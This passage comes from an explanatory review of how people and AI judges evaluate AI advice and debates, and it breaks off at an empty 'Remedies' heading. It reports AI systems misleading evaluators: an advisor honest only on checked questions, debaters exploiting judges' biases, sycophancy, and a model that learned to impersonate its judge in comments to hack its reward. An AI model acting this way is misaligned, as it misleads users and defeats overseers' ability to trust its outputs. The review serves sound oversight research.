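Financial incentives helped a little in one experiment. Some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. They were reminded of this before every question. Participants who could use the AI asked for advice less often when money was at stake and declined to answer more often, but still only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without the AI. At the reported rates, the average participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions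 with the AI and about 3 cents without it.

The researchers chose these questions because the model, Step 3.5 Flash, gets them wrong. The questions concern details too minor to appear in much online text. The researchers also tried them on three leading models, which all missed the hardest question but were often right about the others. The results therefore show how people respond to an available answer, not how often current systems mislead them.

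Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and they couldn't look up the model's record because they never learned its name. If chatbots had usually been right in their experience, they had some reason to expect a right answer here. The rise in their confidence is harder to defend, because nothing in the experiment confirmed that the advice was good. A judge who gets no feedback and consults the AI before forming an opinion also has no answer of her own to compare with its advice, so she can't even use agreement between the two as a guide.

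### From checked questions to unchecked ones

Even a good record covers only the questions that somebody checked. In the earlier example, the pharmacist confirmed a chatbot's answers about 20 pairs of common drugs. A chatbot that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so 20 correct answers don't rule out an error rate that high. This calculation also assumes that the next question is like the first 20.

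A model's accuracy on questions people can check is likely to overstate its accuracy on the rest, even without any dishonesty. A pharmacist can check an answer about two common drugs because researchers have studied them and published the results, and the model probably learned about the drugs from the same kind of text. Published evidence makes a question easy both to check and to answer.

Training can widen the gap between a model's accuracy on questions that can be checked and its accuracy on those that can't. A developer can reward the model for correct answers when there is an answer key, but may have only raters' approval to go on when there isn't one. The model could then learn to be convincing on those questions without being accurate.

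An advisor that can tell which questions are being checked could also answer only those accurately. A pharmacy could set up its chatbot to answer honestly about every pair of drugs in the standard tables, and to favour the pharmacy's own products for pairs the tables don't cover. Every check against the tables would improve the chatbot's record. The helpful advisor in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues behaved somewhat like this, giving four right answers and then a wrong one.

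A judge would therefore like to know why an advisor makes mistakes as well as how often. Honest errors should turn up in a fair sample of questions about as often as they do elsewhere, but an advisor that can recognise the sample may make no deliberate errors in it. In the first experiment, after an advisor had been wrong four times, participants thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been instructed to mislead them.

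One defence is to choose the questions to check at random, after the advisor has answered. Suppose a pharmacist thoroughly investigates one in every 20 of a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot cannot predict which. If it gives 50 misleading answers, the chance that she investigates at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If it gives only one, saved for when the stakes are highest, the chance is 5%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching an advisor that misleads people often than one that does so rarely.

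They also work only if someone can find the answer with enough effort, so they can't add anything to the chatbot's record on drugs that nobody has studied together.

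## Human judges of AI debates and one-sided AI advice

Unlike random checks, debate is meant to work without someone who can find the right answer, because a second AI system attacks the first one's case. The woman with the two drugs might read one system's argument that the tablets are safe together and another's that they are not. If the first said that nobody had reported an interaction, the second could quote a line from the manufacturer's leaflet that names verapamil, so she could read evidence she might never have found herself.

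### The premises of the argument for debate

The conjecture by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on four claims, and each can fail separately:

1. A false answer has a flaw that the opposing system can find.
2. The opposing system gains by exposing the flaw.
3. The judge recognises the flaw once someone points it out.
4. A system attacking a true answer can't invent an objection that looks just as damaging.

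If all four conditions hold, a debater does best by giving the true answer and defending it honestly. The second condition is the easiest to meet, because one side's win is the other side's loss. The others depend on the question, the systems and the judge.

In one of their examples, counting prime numbers, the argument works perfectly. Suppose a system claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The judge has no time to test a million numbers, so the system must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, or they won't add up to it. The opponent points to a half whose count is wrong, the first system splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime, and the first system loses because its claim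 about the number is false.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the judge can do only quick calculations, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who sees one system's answer and evidence, with no opponent, can settle only questions in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The theorem is only an analogy for human debate, since people are not algorithms and no real debater is perfect.

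They also tested debate in a game without words. Two programs each claimed that an image showed a different handwritten digit, and took turns revealing single pixels to a simple classifier acting as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the pixels. But neither program could lie about a pixel, so the game left out the false factual claims that make written arguments hard to judge.

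### Where the premises can fail

In the prime-number debate, the opponent can count the primes in both halves, so it can always find the wrong count. It can't do this against an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate. Suppose a system defends a false answer with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may have good evidence that the answer is false but be unable to identify the wrong step. If it challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times in 100, and may decide that the objection has failed.

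Michael and colleagues explain that the original approach treated a debater's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof that the argument was correct. Obfuscated arguments make this inference unreliable. They leave the question of how often this problem arises in practice to later experiments on harder questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in 2025 called prover–estimator debate, according to Carro and colleagues. The human experiments described below used short arguments about stories or single facts, so they provide little evidence about whether people could cope with a long chain of reasoning.

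The bias towards believable conclusions, described earlier, could make the third premise false. Irving and colleagues ask whether any reply would change the mind of a judge who already believes a debater's false opening claim. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or training people to judge.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which models debate mathematically, warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer. For example, a debater might attack a true answer by raising a rare side effect that sounds alarming but is irrelevant to the question. The honest debater can explain this, but the judge then has to assess that explanation too.

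For questions with no known answer, Irving and colleagues propose telling judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission. Without a required defence, a debater could win every time by saying that nobody can know. The later experiments don't test this rule because they asked judges to choose between two answers.

### Why an assigned side is not evidence

Most debate experiments assign the sides, so each answer gets a defender whether it is true or false. The fact that a system defends an answer is therefore no evidence that the answer is true, as is also the case when a consultant is assigned an answer to defend.

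The debaters' characters still matter because the debaters may pass on real evidence as they argue. The woman can ignore a system's claim that the tablets are dangerous and still care whether it has quoted the leaflet correctly.

Researchers often use two copies of one model as the debaters. Neither copy is more knowledgeable or honest in general, so if one seems more expert, the impression comes from chance, presentation or the side it has to defend. An impression that comes from the side can be informative, because a debater may become evasive when its answer is hard to defend. Similarly, the AI advisors in the puzzle experiments conceded far more often when they were defending a false answer. But a judge who trusts a debater just because it uses longer words or writes more is following a misleading cue.

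In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers instead of assigning sides. Both debaters could choose the same answer, so that nobody rewards a system for defending something false. If an honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues assign sides only in experiments, partly because human debaters may tell the truth simply because they prefer to. Assigning sides removes the information judges could get from the debaters' choices, so the results may understate how well people would judge a debate between systems that had chosen freely.

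### Early experiments

Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested whether arguments for two opposing answers helped judges answer difficult questions about a long text. The writers knew the text, but the judges had not read all of it. Michael and colleagues report that neither one nor two turns of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Their own study, described earlier, also used human debaters and questions from the same collection, but judges could question the debaters and the exchange could run longer. Its judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

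People did the arguing in both studies. Khan and colleagues (2024) instead used language models as debaters, again hiding the source text from the judges. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and choosing more persuasive arguments made the judges even more accurate. Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and added questions for which the debaters had no hidden text. On those questions, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

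The differences suggest that debate helps most when debaters can show the judge something she lacks. A quotation from a story she can't see gives her new evidence, while a debate about a logic puzzle may only rearrange information she already has. Carro and colleagues cite later work by Elasky and colleagues (2026) that fits this explanation. In that work, debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the early studies also differed in length, in the kind of judge and in whether she could ask questions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause.

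More persuasive speakers have the opposite effect in consultancy, where, unlike in a debate, only one side can use the extra skill. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result. Suppose judges accept a weak consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the consultant is right in half the cases, they will be right 70% of the time. If they accept a stronger consultant's right answers 95% of the time and its wrong ones 75% of the time, their accuracy falls to 60%.

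It is less clear how much of debate's benefit comes from the debaters' replies to each other. A judge could instead read a separate case for each answer, which is known as double consultancy. *Confirmation bias* reports that double consultancy was the strongest of the alternatives to debate in another 2024 experiment. Comparing debate with a single consultant therefore mixes two possible benefits, hearing both sides and hearing them challenge each other.

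### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge with firm views may accept the side she already agreed with. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. They judged specific claims from a set of 121, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Someone who believes in masks could easily get that claim wrong, so mainstream views did not guarantee a right answer.

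Participants gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for all the advisors and gave it relevant scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each condition had 448 sessions, but most participants took part in several, so this is less evidence than sessions with 448 different people would provide.

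The consultancy results show how much judges followed an advisor whose side the researchers had assigned. The table gives the share of judges who were right at the end, with their starting accuracy in brackets.

| | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | 89.6% (from 100%) | 18.9% (from 0%) |
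| Consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer | 74.7% (from 0%) | 49.3% (from 100%) |

When consultants disagreed with the judge, they persuaded about 75% of judges if they were right and 51% if they were wrong. So the judges responded to something in the arguments that separated true answers from false ones. Consultancy was still not useful, because the judges' initial answers were mostly right. This gave wrong consultants 140 chances to talk a judge out of a right answer, compared with 83 chances for right consultants to correct a wrong one.

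Rahman and colleagues say that disagreement often made judges resist. But judges switched sides in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant disagreed with them, which suggests they gave way too readily. Across all sessions, they ended up agreeing with the consultant about 73% of the time, although it was right only about half the time.

Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, too small to be statistically significant. Both groups gained almost the same amount from debate, about 7 points, but consultancy lowered accuracy by more than 7 points among people with mainstream views and raised it by 5 points among sceptics.

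Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so if the judges' ratings are read as probabilities, those who had heard a single consultant would have done better by reporting 50% every time.

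### A test with unfamiliar facts

Many people had heard a lot about COVID-19 before that experiment. Carro and colleagues chose the little-known scientific and technological developments described earlier, so that people would have weaker opinions and need more help. They recruited participants online for five experiments and analysed 507 responses. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the debates, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, and the same model acted as the consultant.

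The researchers first asked participants about the general topic, for example whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with the correct general belief. Participants answered a more specific question before and after the debate. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Procedure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
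| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Majority vote of three judges after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote of three judges weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

The gains from debate and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the people who saw debates started with accuracy 10 percentage points below that of people who had a consultant, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more errors to correct. Their final accuracy was also not far above chance. Of the 92 people, 53 were right, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

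The participants who changed their answers provide better evidence. In the debate condition, 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer switched (35%), compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). If the low starting point fully explained the result, people should have been about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. That was roughly the case in the consultancy condition, where 41% of those who started wrong and 44% of those who started right switched.

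Debate produced a significant gain and consultancy didn't, but that alone doesn't prove debate is better. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.25 for the difference in final accuracy, so a gap that large could easily be chance. The p-value for the difference in how much people improved is about 0.03, without correcting for multiple tests. The evidence favours debate, mainly because so few people who started with the right answer abandoned it, but a larger experiment might find a much smaller advantage.

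Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate, so a developer who compared the two methods by people's confidence would have preferred consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned from a debate carried over to related questions. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about a crash in 2000. The evidence for this carryover is weak, because the 58.4% accuracy on the second question was not significantly better than guessing, and the questions before and after the debate were different. That accuracy was close to the accuracy of people who answered the debated question itself, but the true difference could be more than 13 points in either direction.

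### The contrast with AI judges

The same debates did not reliably help AI models. Without instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier Anthropic model, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debates and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. The claim in the paper's title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate is therefore a little too general. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

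These models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate had little to add and could change some right answers to wrong ones. To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to adopt the wrong general belief and others the right one. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was told to adopt. The researchers also told the judges to change their minds if they saw strong reasons, so the result may partly reflect how a model handles two conflicting instructions.

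Some small models judged mostly by the order of the arguments. One of them, Google's Gemma-3-4B, was right 68% of the time when the case for the true answer came first and 27% when it came second. The researchers exposed this problem by showing every debate in both orders. With a single order, the model could have looked like either a fairly good judge or a very bad one.

Carro and colleagues suggest that human judges gained more because the gap between them and the debaters was larger, so the debaters had more to tell them. This is plausible but untested, and people differ from AI models in many other ways that could explain the result. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

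### Votes and juries

The best human result, 65.3%, came from combining people's votes, with more weight given to those who reported more confidence. Carro and colleagues did this after the fact, putting people who had read the same debate in different experiments into 72 groups of three. Weighted voting was right in 47 groups and ordinary majority voting in 45, so there is almost no reason here to prefer one to the other.

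Voting can improve on individuals because their separate mistakes partly cancel out. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

p²(3 − 2p).

A majority vote among independent judges strengthens whatever tendency they have to be right or wrong. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three will be right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 29%.

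A skilled dishonest debater will look for questions on which most people make the same mistake. As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A jury of patients might all find the same reassuring explanation of a drug convincing, and adding more patients wouldn't help. Adding a pharmacist might help if the other jurors could tell when to give her vote more weight.

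Discussing the question with other people after the debate did not improve accuracy. In the experiment with human discussion groups, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the discussion, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the experiment where each person discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose by about 3 points, which could easily be chance. The discussions were short, and a longer one might let people find the evidence behind a disagreement. On these results, though, collecting separate votes takes less effort and is no less accurate.

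In the AI juries, discussion could go wrong when a judge with the right answer gave in to the majority. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the three had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. In these juries, minority judges with the right answer changed it somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

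Discussion did raise the accuracy of groups of seven varied judges, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these groups differed in both model and invented personality, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Overall, larger groups did no better than smaller ones. These findings broadly fit Voudouris and colleagues' warning that adding judges with the same weaknesses helps little.

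### Presentation and the order of speaking

A jury would offer little protection if most people responded to the same irrelevant feature of an argument. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether presentation could change people's verdicts about detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both to use only facts from the story. Participants read the debate but not the story, then decided who was guilty.

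The 369 participants each judged one of 68 debates based on four stories. In 64 of the debates, one side's style of argument was altered to exploit one of four judges' weaknesses: preferring longer answers, being impressed by jargon, overlooking fallacies, or giving too much weight to information that comes first. The altered side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Participants earned an extra $0.50 for identifying the culprit, so they had some reason to judge carefully.

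On average, the alterations raised a side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would normally win half the time would win about 59% of the time with altered speeches, and about 41% if its opponent had them. The estimates for the four types of alteration ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment is therefore evidence that the four styles taken together affect verdicts, but it doesn't show that any one style, such as jargon or length, does.

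The 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of such styles in ordinary debates. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tested them on six AI models. They kept an altered debate only if at least one model's verdict moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated it again. The result shows that people can be vulnerable to debates selected this way, but it doesn't measure how much the average long or technical argument sways them. However, an AI system trained to win could select arguments similarly, by keeping whatever had worked on earlier judges.

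Participants were right 63% of the time when the system accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The innocent suspects in the second pair of stories may have seemed more likely to be guilty. Showing each debate in both orders would separate the two explanations.

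Those two figures also imply that participants were right only slightly more than half the time overall. The experiment had no group that judged without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped. Participants knew only what the two sides reported about a case, so a debater could mislead them by leaving out a fact, without saying anything false. The opponent could have supplied the missing fact, but only if it recognized that the fact mattered.

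After giving their verdict, 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used the altered style. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing the style may have made them discount the argument. But some may have rejected the argument first and then looked for something wrong with it, so the figures don't show that a warning would help.

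Participants who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. This might help, but those who cited it may already have been better judges, or may have read the stories in which the physical evidence was clearest. A judge deciding about two drugs could similarly read the quoted leaflet before considering either system's interpretation of it.

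### How debate changes the role of character

Liu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the effect of a debater's apparent character, because jargon and length can make a debater seem more competent. But their participants did not rate how knowledgeable or honest either side seemed, so it isn't clear whether a longer case worked by making its author seem better informed or by giving more reasons. The studies by Carro and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues measured changes in opinion and confidence but did not vary how competent the debaters appeared.

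According to Michael and colleagues, the original debate proposal included an instruction that judges should automatically vote against any debater caught lying. If lies are easy enough to expose, a debater trained under this rule should learn never to lie. But the rule can also make judges reject correct answers, because the human advisors in the puzzle experiments often said something false while defending the correct answer. GPT-5 did this much less often, so the rule would cause fewer of these errors with advisors like it. None of the experiments in this section compares judges who follow the rule with judges who don't.

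Goodwill should matter less in debate than in ordinary advice. The woman doesn't need either system to care about her, as long as each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But she may still side with the one that seems kinder. Researchers could test this by making one debater warmer while keeping its arguments the same, and assigning it the true answer half the time. Any average shift towards the warmer debater would then be unrelated to which answer was true. The experiments described here did not vary warmth, flattery or apparent candour in this way.

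Participants also could not learn much about a debater from a single exchange. A pharmacist who had judged 50 debates between the same two systems might know that one of them often misquotes leaflets, and would then have good reason to check its next quotation.

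## AI judges, and models trained on judges' approval

An AI model can judge thousands of debates between the same two systems in an afternoon, while few people will read even 50. Developers use AI judges to compare systems and to produce ratings for training other models. An AI judge may be far better informed about pharmacology than a patient asking about two drugs, and it has no personal stake in the answer. But it often has to judge claims it can't check, and it was trained on human writing, so it may respond to many of the same cues as human judges.

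### What sways an AI judge

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), an early comparison, found that both people and models changed some of their verdicts when researchers added invented references or decorative formatting to answers without improving their content.

Later experiments isolate the effect of the supposed author. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose between two answers to a factual question or two creative texts. They put a false label on each text, then swapped the labels and asked again. The models tended to favour texts labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as a human's, then an AI's, then an unknown author's. Dates also affected choices on the factual questions, where GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the dates were swapped.

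Some of this is reasonable. By the Bayesian account, a judge who can't check an answer should give some weight to an expert's name, and the models had no way to know that the labels were false. A 2025 explanation of a scientific question may also be better than one from 1950. But when the models gave the required reasons for their verdicts, they hardly ever mentioned the supposed author. Someone checking those reasons would read about clarity and detail without learning that a label had changed the result.

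*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested models on scientific, legal and medical tasks and found that how far they departed from their own reasoning often depended on the status of the supposed expert who endorsed an answer.

An AI judge that collects its own evidence can still be swayed by a false expert opinion. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether a database transfer had moved all 200 records. Both confirmed that it had, but one had also received a false expert opinion that something was wrong, and it judged the transfer a failure.

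Explanations can sway an AI judge even when they don't appeal to authority. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 AI judges a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer. The pictures included medical images and charts, and the judges could in principle check the answers against them. Another model had produced the answers, 96 of them wrong and 84 right. The table shows how often the judges rejected the answers on average.

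| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |

The explanations made judges more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, but did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the extra right answers they accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

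To persuade judges, an explanation had to support the particular answer. Generic text with no details about the picture made them slightly less accepting. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasive techniques, from threats to packing in as much information as possible. On average, these worked no better than a plain explanation. In the political experiments with people in Britain, by contrast, supplying many facts was the most effective strategy, but those experiments measured changes in opinion, not verdicts about pictures.

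Explanations did not mislead every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although explanations did sway Luna on a second set of questions. Warning judges to be careful, or having them solve the problem first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that an AI judge's mistakes mostly don't fall equally on right and wrong answers. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, and the judge decided whether it was correct. Sometimes the judge saw only the solution, sometimes the model also defended it, and sometimes a critic said whether it agreed. The critic was free to agree, so its opinion carried information that an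 assigned opponent's would not.

In 14 of the 20 combinations of five model pairs and four procedures, at least 70% of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong answers. For one pair of Qwen models, about a quarter of the proposed programs were wrong. The published figures imply that the judge accepted roughly 60% of these wrong programs after a one-sided defence and about a third with a critic, while rejecting only about 5% of the right ones in both cases.

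The puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that people also accept many well-defended wrong answers, but the tasks are too different to tell whether people or models are more easily misled.

On the logic puzzles, a one-sided defence did help judges recognise right answers they would otherwise have rejected. For one judge, Claude Opus 4.5, wrongful rejections fell from 21.0% of all cases to 2.5%, while wrongful acceptances rose from 16.0% to 27.7%. The judge made fewer mistakes overall, but a model trained on its approval would be rewarded for wrong answers more often.

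Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge must also check what the critic says. In the pairings where debate failed, judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise rather than a claim to check. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts after a one-sided defence, but in only 31% after a debate.

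In one case, a critic correctly pointed out that a program would fail if its input was zero. This was easy to check, but the judge replied that the program contained a special rule for zero and declared the solution correct with 99% confidence. The program had no such rule.

These findings come from only five pairings, and an AI model classified the judges' behaviour without a human checking its classifications. They do suggest that before relying on an AI judge, a developer could give it questions with known answers to see whether it tests an objection or merely repeats it. On the pairings where debate helped, nearly all the improvement came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict.

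### Whether models and people find the same things persuasive

Developers might hope to use AI judges as stand-ins for people, for example to find out whether a chatbot's arguments are likely to mislead its users. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how well models predict what persuades a person. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models took the role of the poster and judged separately whether each reply would change their view.

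The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so asking several models would not have fixed the problem.

Long replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Assertive wording and ideas that were not in the original post influenced people more than models. Replies that stayed close to the post worked better on models, and experience, expertise and authoritative sources influenced models more than people. Purely emotional appeals seemed to sway models less, changing people's minds 42% of the time and the models' verdicts 24%. But only about 60 of the 6,000 or so replies relied on emotion alone, so that comparison is fairly weak.

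The models' verdicts also depended heavily on the role the researchers gave them. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict, as outside observers, how the poster would react, all eight became harder to persuade. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrong predictions that a reply would succeed fell from 37.6% to 8.6% of all judgments.

These findings mean that an argument that fails to persuade an AI judge may still persuade a person. They don't show that models are worse than people at recognising the truth, because a false reply can also change someone's mind. AI judges and people share some weaknesses, since the detective-story debates that Liu and colleagues selected for their effect on AI judges also swayed people.

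### Debaters and their apparent beliefs

If a model argues better when it believes what it says, debate could reward integrity even where the judge can't check the facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They took a model's "belief" to be the answer it gave most often in five attempts, and dropped questions on which any model's answer changed after rewording. Four models then argued for and against their apparent beliefs, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

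All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the answer they appeared to believe. But another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments and rated those against the debater's apparent belief as clearer and more relevant. Training a model to produce high-quality arguments could therefore have a different effect from training it to win.

The result only weakly supports the idea that honesty is persuasive. A stable answer to an opinion question may reflect a habit of wording as much as a belief. The judge also picked the same side of a given question in about 78% to 86% of its verdicts, largely regardless of who was debating. If the judge and debaters lean the same way on most of these questions, a debater would win more often when arguing for its apparent belief simply because the judge already agreed with it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's views probably mattered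 and that their measure of belief is weak. They used no human judges.

The researchers also found that when they described a judge who disagreed with a model's apparent belief, the model often chose to defend the judge's side. This matters for the original proposal, which lets debaters choose their answers. If a debater chooses its answer to suit the judge, the choice gives her no more information than an assigned side would.

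### How approval becomes a reward

As explained at the start, developers usually fit a second model to the choices of raters, who may be people or AI models, and then train the first model to win its approval. The second model, called a reward model, gives each answer a score, r. For two answers to the same question, A and B, the scores usually have to satisfy

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

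The developer then adjusts the first model to produce high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much. Whether an answer is true affects this training only through the rater's choices. When an AI judge scores each answer directly, the developer can skip the reward model, but an answer's truth still affects its score only as far as the judge recognises it.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this can amplify a cue. Suppose raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones on some subject. When two answers are otherwise alike, they choose the confident one 70% of the time. If β is the strength of the penalty for changing, ideal training changes the odds that an answer sounds confident as follows:

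odds after training = odds before training × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

With β at 0.25, the odds of a confident-sounding answer rise about 30-fold, so a model that sounded confident in half its answers before training would sound confident in 97% of them afterward. If tone and accuracy were unrelated and 60% of its answers were right before training, 60% would still be right, but raters would like its answers much more.

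If the model used to sound confident mainly when it was right, training on judges' approval would also make its confident tone useless as evidence that it is right, as imitation did with the careful tone in the earlier example. The same can happen with length, references, warmth or agreement. If the cue also lowers accuracy, as packing in facts did in the political experiments, training can make the model less accurate as well as more persuasive.

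The first studies of this problem examined what raters preferred. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people chose in a widely used set of ratings. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that an assertive style made raters less likely to notice factual errors. It also found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

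*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested the effect of training more directly. Wen and colleagues trained small, older models and had people with limited time evaluate their answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted incorrect answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

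More recent work suggests that what raters reward depends on who they are and where they rate. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva and colleagues used software to find the features that best explained people's choices in seven sets of ratings. Reddit users liked informality and jokes, while raters in two other sets disliked them. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, tended to vote against answers that refused a request, even when the alternative was toxic. After the researchers corrected harmful examples in that data, models trained on it became safer without losing general ability. A developer can use this method to check whether raters reward confidence, but would still need some questions with known answers to check whether the confident answers are right.

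AI raters are open to the same kind of exploitation. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had an answer key that the judge did not have. During training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of right answers peaked and then fell.

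The model had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Without an answer key, the developer would have seen only the judge's rising approval.

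### Remedies and their results

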